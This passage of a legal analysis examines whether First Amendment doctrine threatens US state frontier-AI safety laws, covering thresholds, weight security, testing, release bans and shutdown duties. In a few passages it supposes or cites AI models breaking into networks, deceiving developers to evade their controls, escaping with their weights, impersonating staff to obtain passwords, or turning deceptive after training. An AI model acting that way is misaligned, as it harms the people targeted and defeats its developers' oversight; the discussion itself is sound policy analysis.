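| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement and share administrative costs (New York and Illinois) | No | Yes |
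| Undergo an annual independent audit (Illinois) | No | Yes |

A developer below the computing threshold has none of these duties, however much it earns. The developer of a specialized model has none either, because all three laws cover only models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium. The engrossed Illinois text has no such exemption.

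The legislatures used computing power as a rough measure of how capable a model is, and revenue mostly as a measure of whether a company can afford to comply. California's legislature wrote in its findings that the law should track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, so the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions.

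New York originally based its definition of a large developer on computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the 2026 amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue threshold. The change simplified compliance for companies that operate in both states, but it also replaced a measure related to danger with one related to money, which would matter under *Tandon*.

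### Two developers on either side of the revenue line

Suppose two California companies, Alder and Birch, each train a chatbot with 2 × 10^26 operations. The models are equally capable, and a thief could do equal harm with either. Alder earned $510 million last year and Birch earned $490 million, so SB 53 requires only Alder to write and follow a framework for protecting its weights. Alder breaks its framework by moving the weights to a poorly guarded server, and the state seeks a penalty. Birch keeps its weights on an equally poorly guarded server but has not violated SB 53.

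A court borrowing *Tandon*'s reasoning would begin with California's interest in preventing catastrophes. It would then ask whether the exempt company, Birch, threatens that interest as much as the regulated one, Alder, and Birch plainly does. California's explanation is that compliance costs weigh more on smaller companies, but that does not make Birch's server any safer, just as being small did not make the small slaughterhouses in Hialeah any cleaner. The court would conclude that the law is not general and apply strict scrutiny. California's interest is surely compelling, but the state would have trouble explaining why it needs Alder's framework but not Birch's.

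This version of the argument uses the wrong comparison, however. Under *Tandon*, a court asks whether a law favors *secular* activity over religion, so the equivalent question for speech is whether a law favors activity that expresses nothing over expression. Birch also makes a chatbot, so exempting it is like exempting a second church rather than a secular business such as a hair salon. Alder needs a comparison such as a biotechnology company whose specialized model designs proteins and never writes a sentence. If that model could help someone make a pathogen and the law exempts it, Alder has a much better argument. California would reply that a chatbot can guide a novice through every step, while the protein model helps only experts. The court would have to decide from the evidence whether that is true before it could choose the level of scrutiny.

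The computing threshold is easier to defend. If Birch had used 9 × 10^25 operations, California could say that models below the line are less dangerous as a group, even if two models on either side of it are nearly identical. That is a claim about risk, which *Tandon* allows. The claim would weaken if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, and the annual review exists partly to catch that. New York's exemption for academic research would be harder to defend, because it depends on why someone is building a model, and a stolen university model could be as dangerous as a stolen commercial one.

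Under *Arcara*, the comparison between Alder and Birch hardly matters. The court would first ask what Alder did to incur the penalty. Alder left a file on an insecure server, which expresses nothing. The court would then ask whether the law inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. The revenue line is irrelevant to that question because it separates one chatbot company from another. Alder would have to argue that everyone above the line is a speaker, just as it would if the line were at $5 million or did not exist. If that argument failed, the state would need only a rational basis, and it is clearly rational to spare companies that can less easily afford the work.

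The line would matter again if Alder won that argument, because SB 53 would then look more like the ink tax in *Minneapolis Star* than the wage law in *Oklahoma Press*.

### A wage law with a size threshold in Seattle

Seattle's 2014 minimum-wage ordinance is a useful test of how far a size rule can go. It required employers with more than 500 workers in the United States to reach $15 an hour several years before smaller ones. For a franchise, such as a hotel operating under a national brand, the city counted every worker in the network. A franchisee with ten employees could therefore be a large employer, while an independent competitor of the same size was a small one.

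The franchisees' trade association sued, and in *International Franchise Association v. Seattle* (2015), the Ninth Circuit refused to block the ordinance. The association argued, among other things, that the city had defined franchises partly by their shared trademarks and marketing plans, which are forms of speech. The court applied *Arcara*'s two exceptions and held that the business relationship between a franchisor and a franchisee has no significant expressive element. It also held that the wage law did not single out people engaged in expression, even though a company's trademark helped determine which schedule it was on.

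The court also rejected an equal protection claim. Seattle could reasonably think that franchisees benefit from belonging to a large network and can adjust to higher wages faster. Franchisees disputed this, but under rational-basis review the city did not have to prove it.

The AI laws similarly include affiliates when they count revenue. A ten-person laboratory that trains a frontier model is a large developer if a company with $600 million in revenue controls it, but not if it is independent. The Seattle case suggests that this difference in treatment is not in itself a First Amendment problem. The decision binds federal trial courts in California, but it came early in the lawsuit, and the court decided only that the association was unlikely to win.

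The Seattle case does not settle the harder part of Alder's case. Seattle's wage law covered restaurants, hotels and every other kind of employer, so its size rule divided a group that was clearly not made up of speakers. SB 53 covers only companies that train frontier models. California can cite the Seattle case to defend the $500 million line, but it needs another argument to show that the companies on either side of that line are not speakers.

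### Whether speech law should borrow the stricter test

The first argument for borrowing it is consistency. Both rights are in the same amendment, and Scalia justified the religion rule by pointing to the speech rule. Nestor (2021) argues in *Revisiting Smith* that *Smith* should be abandoned partly because it fits poorly with related decisions. *Religious Liberty and Judicial Deference* similarly complains that under *Smith*, courts give the government a kind of deference on religious claims that they "long ago abandoned for other constitutional rights". That overlooks *Arcara*, which gives the government the same deference when a law burdens speech incidentally. But someone who accepts the complaint could reasonably want both rules tightened.

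Exemptions can also cast doubt on a law's stated purpose. If California says that poorly guarded model weights could lead to thousands of deaths but exempts companies with $490 million in revenue, a judge may question how seriously the state takes that risk. And legislators can use exemptions to spare politically influential groups and leave the burden on those they dislike. Under *Tandon*, courts can guard against this without requiring proof of a bad motive.

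The objections are stronger. The most basic is that *Tandon* leads to strict scrutiny, while a law that burdens plainly expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message usually gets only intermediate scrutiny. If courts applied *Tandon* unchanged to AI laws, a developer would get more protection for leaving a file on an insecure server than O'Brien got for burning his draft card. A court could avoid this by treating a comparable exemption as a reason for intermediate scrutiny, but it would then be inventing a new test.

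The number of possible claims is another problem. A religious objector has to show that a law burdens a sincere religious practice, which most businesses cannot do. But nearly every business communicates, and nearly every regulation exempts someone. Food-safety, tax and employment laws often have size thresholds, and a publisher or software company above a threshold could point to a smaller, exempt company that posed the same risk. Burger wrote *Arcara* to avoid reviewing ordinary laws in this way.

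Speech law also has its own protections against the abuses that concerned the Court in the religion cases. When a law receives First Amendment scrutiny, judges treat unexplained exemptions as evidence that it does not serve its stated purpose. *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988) protects against much of the same abuse as *Fulton*. An Ohio mayor had almost unlimited power to refuse permits for newspaper racks on city sidewalks, and the Court let a newspaper challenge the ordinance before he had denied it a permit. The Court limited this protection to laws closely connected with expression and said that ordinary building permits pose little danger of censorship.

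That limit matters for New York, where large developers must send the state a summary of their internal-use risks every three months unless they request another schedule and a state office agrees. A developer could call this a system of individual exceptions under *Fulton*, but under *Lakewood* it would have to show that an official could use the power over its schedule to influence what it says, which seems unlikely.

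Borrowing the general applicability test from religion cases would also tie speech law to a standard that is still changing. The Free Speech Center's *Supreme Court hears challenge to Catholic preschools' exclusion from Colo.-funded program* (2026) reports that when Justice Sotomayor said at oral argument that the Court had "a clear line", the government's lawyer replied that it "currently has a mess". Some justices may instead want religion law to borrow from speech law. In *Fulton*, Justice Barrett wrote that she hesitated to replace *Smith* with automatic strict scrutiny, partly because the Court's handling of general laws that affect speech and assembly had been "much more nuanced".

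Finally, a developer that won on this theory might gain nothing from it. California could fix the unequal treatment by removing the revenue threshold, which would require Birch to write a framework as well. Alder's duties would stay the same, and the smaller companies the legislature had tried to spare would take on new ones.

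## Cybersecurity, testing and shutdown duties put through the test

Taken together, the cases from *Arcara* onward give a judge four questions to ask about any safety duty:

1. What act or failure triggers the penalty?
2. Is that act expressive?
3. Does the law single out people engaged in expression?
4. Must the developer say something, or change what its model says?

If the act is not expressive and the answers to the last two questions are both no, the duty probably needs only a rational basis. The answers depend on the statute's exact words.

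### The wording of the duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have set direct requirements for developers on security, testing and shutdown. After vetoing it, Newsom convened a working group to develop a new policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The law that followed instead requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York and Illinois use nearly the same phrase, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York's rewrite closely tracks California's law.

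| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" | Describe "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" |
| Testing | Assess whether the model is "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm" | Describe "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities |
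| Release | Do not release the model if there is "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Describe "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" |
| Shutdown | "Implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" | No mention of shutdown, but describe "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" |

Only SB 1047 imposed direct duties on cybersecurity, testing and shutdown. The enacted laws require a developer to publish a plan and penalize it for departing from that plan. They set no minimum standard of security, and neither California nor New York lists poor security as a violation in itself. A developer can also lower its standard if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Moving model weights to a cheaper server could therefore violate the law until the company rewrote its framework to allow the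 move.

The three enacted laws differ in small ways. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's text requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. More detailed promises are easier to enforce. Illinois also requires an annual outside audit starting in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement a significant step beyond the other two laws. But the auditor mostly measures the company against its own framework, so the audit does not set a minimum standard either.

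### Securing the weights

Under SB 1047, a developer that failed to install reasonable protections would have violated the security duty. The state could collect a penalty only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. In other cases, the attorney general could ask a court to order better security. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which usually meant more than $10 million because the bill generally covered models that cost more than $100 million to train.

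The first two questions are easy to answer because leaving a server unprotected communicates nothing, and the state could prove the violation without reading any of the model's answers.

The state's position on the third question is stronger because companies with no connection to publishing already face similar rules. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computer systems three times and stole personal and payment data from hundreds of thousands of guests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, sued Wyndham, alleging that it had allowed easily guessed passwords and let its hotels store card numbers in readable text. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the Third Circuit held that the agency could treat such poor security as an unfair business practice, and the First Amendment played no part in the decision.

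The FTC could bring the same kind of case against a newspaper that lost its subscribers' card numbers or a frontier developer that lost its users' chat logs. A law that general fits *Arcara* almost perfectly, but it doesn't cover the theft of a model well, because an unfairness claim requires a substantial injury to consumers. If a criminal stole a model's weights and used them to attack a water utility, the victims might never have dealt with the developer. A state that wants a clear rule against this danger probably has to write a new law, and if that law names AI developers, they can argue that it singles out speakers.

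SB 1047 was less vulnerable to that argument than the enacted laws are. It covered any AI model above its computing and cost thresholds, including one that only designed proteins. The enacted laws cover only models "designed for generality of output", which best describes chatbots. SB 1047 also imposed duties on companies that operate large computing clusters and rent them to all kinds of customers. A developer could still respond that most models expensive enough to qualify produce text, but the state would have a good reply based on the bill's wording.

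The fourth question reveals a flaw in SB 1047's security duty. The bill required protections against "misuse" of a model as well as unauthorized access to it. A paying customer who persuades a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon misuses it without breaking into anything, and changing the chatbot's answers might be the developer's only way to prevent this. A court might read "misuse" narrowly because the word appears in a list of cybersecurity protections. A legislature could avoid the problem by leaving the word out.

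The enacted laws have no such flaw, because they refer only to the "unauthorized" modification or transfer of "unreleased" weights. A developer can still choose to publish its weights, so a court can enforce a framework's security promises without deciding whether weights are speech. A law that forbade all transfers of weights outside the company would raise that question again.

The enacted laws have a different weakness. The state must rely on a document it forced the company to write. *Wyndham* helps less here. The FTC also accused the hotel group of deceiving customers with a privacy policy that overstated its security, but that claim was not part of the appeal, and no statute like SB 53 specified what the policy had to cover.

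California and New York have a partial substitute. Both forbid large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company says its weights are encrypted when they are not, the state can punish the falsehood. But this regulates speech, so the state would have to defend it as a rule against deception and could not rely on the conduct argument.

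### Running tests and grading answers

A developer would have violated SB 1047's testing duty by releasing a model without assessing it. Neither running a test nor skipping one is expressive. The bill would also have required the developer to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. A developer could call that record compelled speech, like the assessments in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, though a factual record would be easier to defend than those assessments.

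The harder problem is deciding what counts as failing a safety test. SB 1047's definition of critical harm included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting, a cyberattack" on critical infrastructure. This wording covers two very different tests: whether a model can carry out an attack and whether it can give precise instructions for one.

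Testers could find out whether a model would conduct an attack by connecting it to a closed network that imitates a power company's and checking the logs to see whether it broke in. To find out whether the model would give precise instructions for an attack, someone would have to read its answers and judge how useful they were. A developer whose model failed the break-in test would have to change how the model acts, while one whose model failed the instruction test would have to change what it says.

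SB 1047 excluded harms caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The exclusion would help the state show that it was not restricting more speech than necessary, since a model could still repeat what is in a library book. But it would not make the grading a regulation of conduct, because applying it would require someone to compare the model's text with other texts.

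A state might try to avoid reading a model's answers by measuring what people can do with them. Researchers could give half of a group of novices access to the model and the other half only an internet search engine, then count how many in each half completed a harmless laboratory task that resembles growing a pathogen. This would give the state better evidence of danger, and the score would not depend on anyone's opinion of the text. The First Amendment question would remain, because the model would have helped the novices by telling them things, and Coenen's strictest tier covers speech that the state punishes because of its effect on an audience.

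Mark and Scher accept that a court may well treat text-based safety tests as content-based. They expect that guarding against biological misuse will require developers to filter text by its content. They also point out that training can have side effects. In one study they cite, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and some then gave malicious and deceptive answers in unrelated conversations. Safety training can also worsen a model's political biases, so a rule about pathogens might indirectly change what a chatbot says about taxes.

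They reply that the tests are meant to contain dangerous conduct, such as scheming against human control, not to censor ideas. They contrast this with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that tells users to "talk about something else" when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests. They see stopping a model from producing instructions for a biological weapon as more like banning conduct.

The contrast shows that the two restrictions have very different purposes. But Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, before the Supreme Court refused in *Chiles* to treat a counselor's advice as conduct. Since *Chiles*, the purpose of a test has been a better argument that a rule survives First Amendment scrutiny than that it escapes it. The objection about side effects is weaker, because a rule that requires testing only for pathogen instructions does not require a developer to train its model clumsily.

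### Barring release and the prior-restraint objection

If a model fails a required test, a state may want to keep it off the market. Mark and Scher argue that if the First Amendment protects models, requiring government approval before their release would be a prior restraint.

A classic prior restraint prohibits a publication outright. Courts almost never allow one, and Mark and Scher cite the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 for the standard that a publication can be stopped only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country. In 1979, however, a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government gave up the case after another newspaper published the information. Mark and Scher think that secrecy rules for AI research would face the same standard, and that courts might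 find the danger too speculative because AI had not yet shown comparable destructive power.

An administrative prior restraint is a licensing system that requires speakers to get permission first. It can be valid if the law sets clear standards for granting or refusing permission, requires a prompt decision, provides access to a court and makes the government justify a refusal. Mark and Scher put the approval of AI models in this category and think a careful legislature could meet all four conditions. They add that the safeguards are unnecessary if a court considers the system content-neutral and it controls only the time, place and manner of speech.

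The best reply to the prior-restraint objection starts from their own examples of approval systems, which include drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors. The Food and Drug Administration keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe, and nobody calls this a prior restraint, because a drug is not speech. The objection therefore works only if releasing a model is expression, which courts have not settled. It is weakest when a state holds back a model for breaking into a test network, and much stronger when the model failed the test because of what it wrote.

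Supporters of safety laws do not rely entirely on this reply, and they also prepare for First Amendment scrutiny. Salib and colleagues, who compared a release ban to a ban on outdoor fires, mostly argue that SB 1047 would have passed intermediate scrutiny. They concede that a state would fail even that test if it rejected developers' safety certifications without reading them or deliberately set standards that nobody could meet. As a fallback, they point out that courts allow restrictions on speech that is integral to a crime or materially assists foreign terrorists. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give AI models a high level of protection.

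SB 1047 would have let the developer judge for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state could have sued if it disagreed, so the bill did not create a licensing system. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Alexander* suggests that punishing a release afterward is not a prior restraint. But the bill would also have let the attorney general seek an injunction, and a court order forbidding a release in advance would be a prior restraint if the model were protected expression. A legislature could avoid this problem by allowing only penalties after release, but it would then lose the remedy it needs most, because nobody can recall published weights.

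None of the enacted laws bars the release of a model that fails a test. New York and Illinois do forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. New York's statement mainly identifies the company, its offices, its major owners and its contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years. Officials do not judge the model, so the requirement resembles ordinary business registration more than a license. However, the state office decides what the form must contain and may require more information. If it used that power to delay a model it disliked, the developer could argue that the law has none of the safeguards required of a licensing system.

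### Having an off switch and having to use it

SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a model and the operation of every copy under the developer's control. Copies that other people had downloaded could keep running. The bill required developers to be able to carry out a shutdown and to consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure. It did not specify when they had to shut a model down. Each developer had to describe those conditions in its own safety protocol and follow it.

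The duty to have an off switch passes the four questions about as easily as the duty to secure the weights. A developer would violate it by not having a switch, which expresses nothing, and could comply without changing any of the model's answers. Companies that operate computing clusters also had to be able to shut off the machines their customers were using to train or run models, whatever those models produced, which makes it harder to describe the duty as aimed at speakers.

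Actually shutting a model down is different, because the model can no longer answer anyone. Suppose a state orders a developer to take a chatbot offline after the chatbot breaks into a hospital's network. The state would compare the order to the closure of Cloud Books. Burger did not consider how many customers the store had when he held that the First Amendment did not apply, so under *Arcara* it should not matter that a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

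But the closure order in *Arcara* applied to a building, and Cloud Books could have sold the same books next door. The closest equivalent for AI is an order to close a dangerous data center, which would let the developer run the same model elsewhere. An order to shut down the model itself would apply on every server, much as if New York had forbidden every store to sell a particular book.

This difference may not save the developer, because neither of *Arcara*'s exceptions depends on whether the speaker can move, and Ferris Alexander lost his entire stock. But the size of the loss could influence a judge. When Congress threatened to close TikTok, the Supreme Court assumed that First Amendment scrutiny applied. A court could easily do the same with a shutdown order, and the state would then need evidence that it had to stop the whole service.

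The reason for the shutdown matters more than the number of users. SB 1047's list of safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the escape of a model's weights. If a shutdown order depends on events like these, the state can usually prove its case from access logs, without showing that the model said anything objectionable.

If a law required a shutdown when a model produces extremist or dangerous content, the closest precedent would be *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Minnesota had allowed courts to shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers as public nuisances, and officials used the law against a Minneapolis weekly that had accused them of tolerating gangsters. The Supreme Court held that closing a newspaper because of its past articles was an unconstitutional prior restraint. *Arcara* also concerned a nuisance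 law that could close a business, but the results differed because Minnesota acted against what the newspaper had printed, while New York acted against sex in a store. Comparing a content-based shutdown law to *Near* depends on a chatbot's answers being protected speech.

Some unauthorized actions consist of words. An AI agent might email an employee, pretend to be a technician and ask for a password. A state would have to read the email to prove the fraud, but fraud does not become protected speech because it is committed with words. In *Chiles*, the Court expressly left room for laws that restrict speech integral to separate unlawful conduct.

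The enacted laws treat a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident if the model does it to get around the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. If a future law required a shutdown after such an incident, the state might have to show that the model had deceived the developer. The developer would have trouble claiming the deception as its own expression, since it was the target. Users could still object that they had lost a tool for speaking and reading.

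### One statute in two drafts

A hypothetical state that wants to prevent theft, dangerous releases and loss of control could write its law in either of these ways:

| Subject | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who trains or stores any type of AI model above a set level of computing power, and operators of large computing clusters | Companies that offer a chatbot to more than one million users |
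| Security | Encrypt the weights and use the access controls listed in the statute | Take reasonable steps to prevent theft or misuse |
| Testing | Run listed tests on a closed network to see whether the model breaks into other machines or copies itself | Show a state commissioner that the model does not give dangerous or irresponsible answers |
| Release | Keep a model that fails on the closed network until it passes | Obtain the commissioner's approval |
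| Shutdown | Be able to stop every copy under one's control, and stop any copy that enters a computer without permission until someone has blocked its access | Suspend the service if the commissioner finds its answers a threat to public safety |
| Documents | In a separate section, report whether the model passed each test | Publish an essay on the model's gravest risks and how the company will shape its answers |

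Draft A would probably escape First Amendment scrutiny, except for its reporting section. Each penalty depends on an unencrypted file, a missing test, a missing switch or a computer break-in. The law binds companies whose models design proteins or control factories, not only those that produce text. A developer could comply without changing how its chatbot discusses any subject. No official has discretion over a release, which reduces the danger of censorship even if a court decides that releasing a model is expressive.

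The reporting section compels speech, but only factual statements. If a court struck it down, the other duties could remain in force, especially if the law had a severability clause like those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Draft B would almost certainly face First Amendment scrutiny if a court considered chatbot answers protected, and its publishing requirement would face scrutiny even if the court did not. The draft covers only chatbot companies. Its tests and shutdown rule depend on what the chatbot says, and terms such as "irresponsible" could cover unpopular opinions. The commissioner could refuse approval without a clear standard or a deadline. The required essay would also compel companies to give an opinion on a disputed question. After *Chiles*, calling these rules "operational safety controls" would not help the state.

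A challenger could still argue that Draft A's neutral wording was a pretext, or that nearly all models above the computing threshold are chatbots. A court that accepted the second argument might apply intermediate scrutiny to the whole law, so the state should collect evidence for its rules anyway.

Draft A's main defect is that it does nothing about a chatbot that teaches a novice to make a pathogen, which may be the danger that worries legislators most. To address that danger, the state would need a rule about the model's answers. It could put that rule in its own section, limit it to detailed assistance that is not available elsewhere, and collect evidence that such assistance makes attacks easier. The rule might survive intermediate or even strict scrutiny, but the state should not expect a court to treat it as a regulation of conduct.

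### The additional risk in New York

Even Draft A might receive closer review in New York. In the bookstore case, New York's highest court read the state constitution to require judges to consider a law's effect on protected activity. A developer could use that rule to challenge the RAISE Act, but not SB 53 or SB 315.

The developer would normally have to bring the state constitutional claim in a New York court, because federal courts generally cannot order state officials to obey state law. It could also raise the claim as a defense if the attorney general sued for a penalty. A victory based only on New York's constitution would be final, since the U.S. Supreme Court does not review state courts' interpretations of their own constitutions.

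The RAISE Act's penalties would probably survive this test when the violation concerns security. The maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, which is at most 0.6 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, so it would rarely stop anyone from offering a chatbot. Such a fine affects speech only slightly and indirectly, like the arrest of a reporter for a traffic violation.

An order to stop a popular model would be much riskier. If a court decided that New York's constitution protects the model's output or people's use of it, the state would have to show that the shutdown was no broader than necessary. It might first have to try disconnecting the model from outside tools, suspending the user whose agent caused the harm, or returning to an earlier version. In an emergency, a court would probably let the state stop the model for a few hours without trying each of these measures.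 A one-year shutdown would be much harder to justify. Draft A's rule fits this approach fairly well, because it stops only the copy that broke in and lets it run again once someone has blocked its access.

The RAISE Act does not order shutdowns, so for now the greatest risk comes from its registration rule. If a large developer let its disclosure statement expire, the state might ask a court to take its chatbot offline. Under *Arcara*, failing to file a form is not expressive, so the court could grant the request without First Amendment review if it found that the law did not single out speakers. Under New York's constitution, the developer could point to the statute's milder remedy, a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a current statement. The state would then have to explain why an expired statement justifies cutting off service to millions of people.
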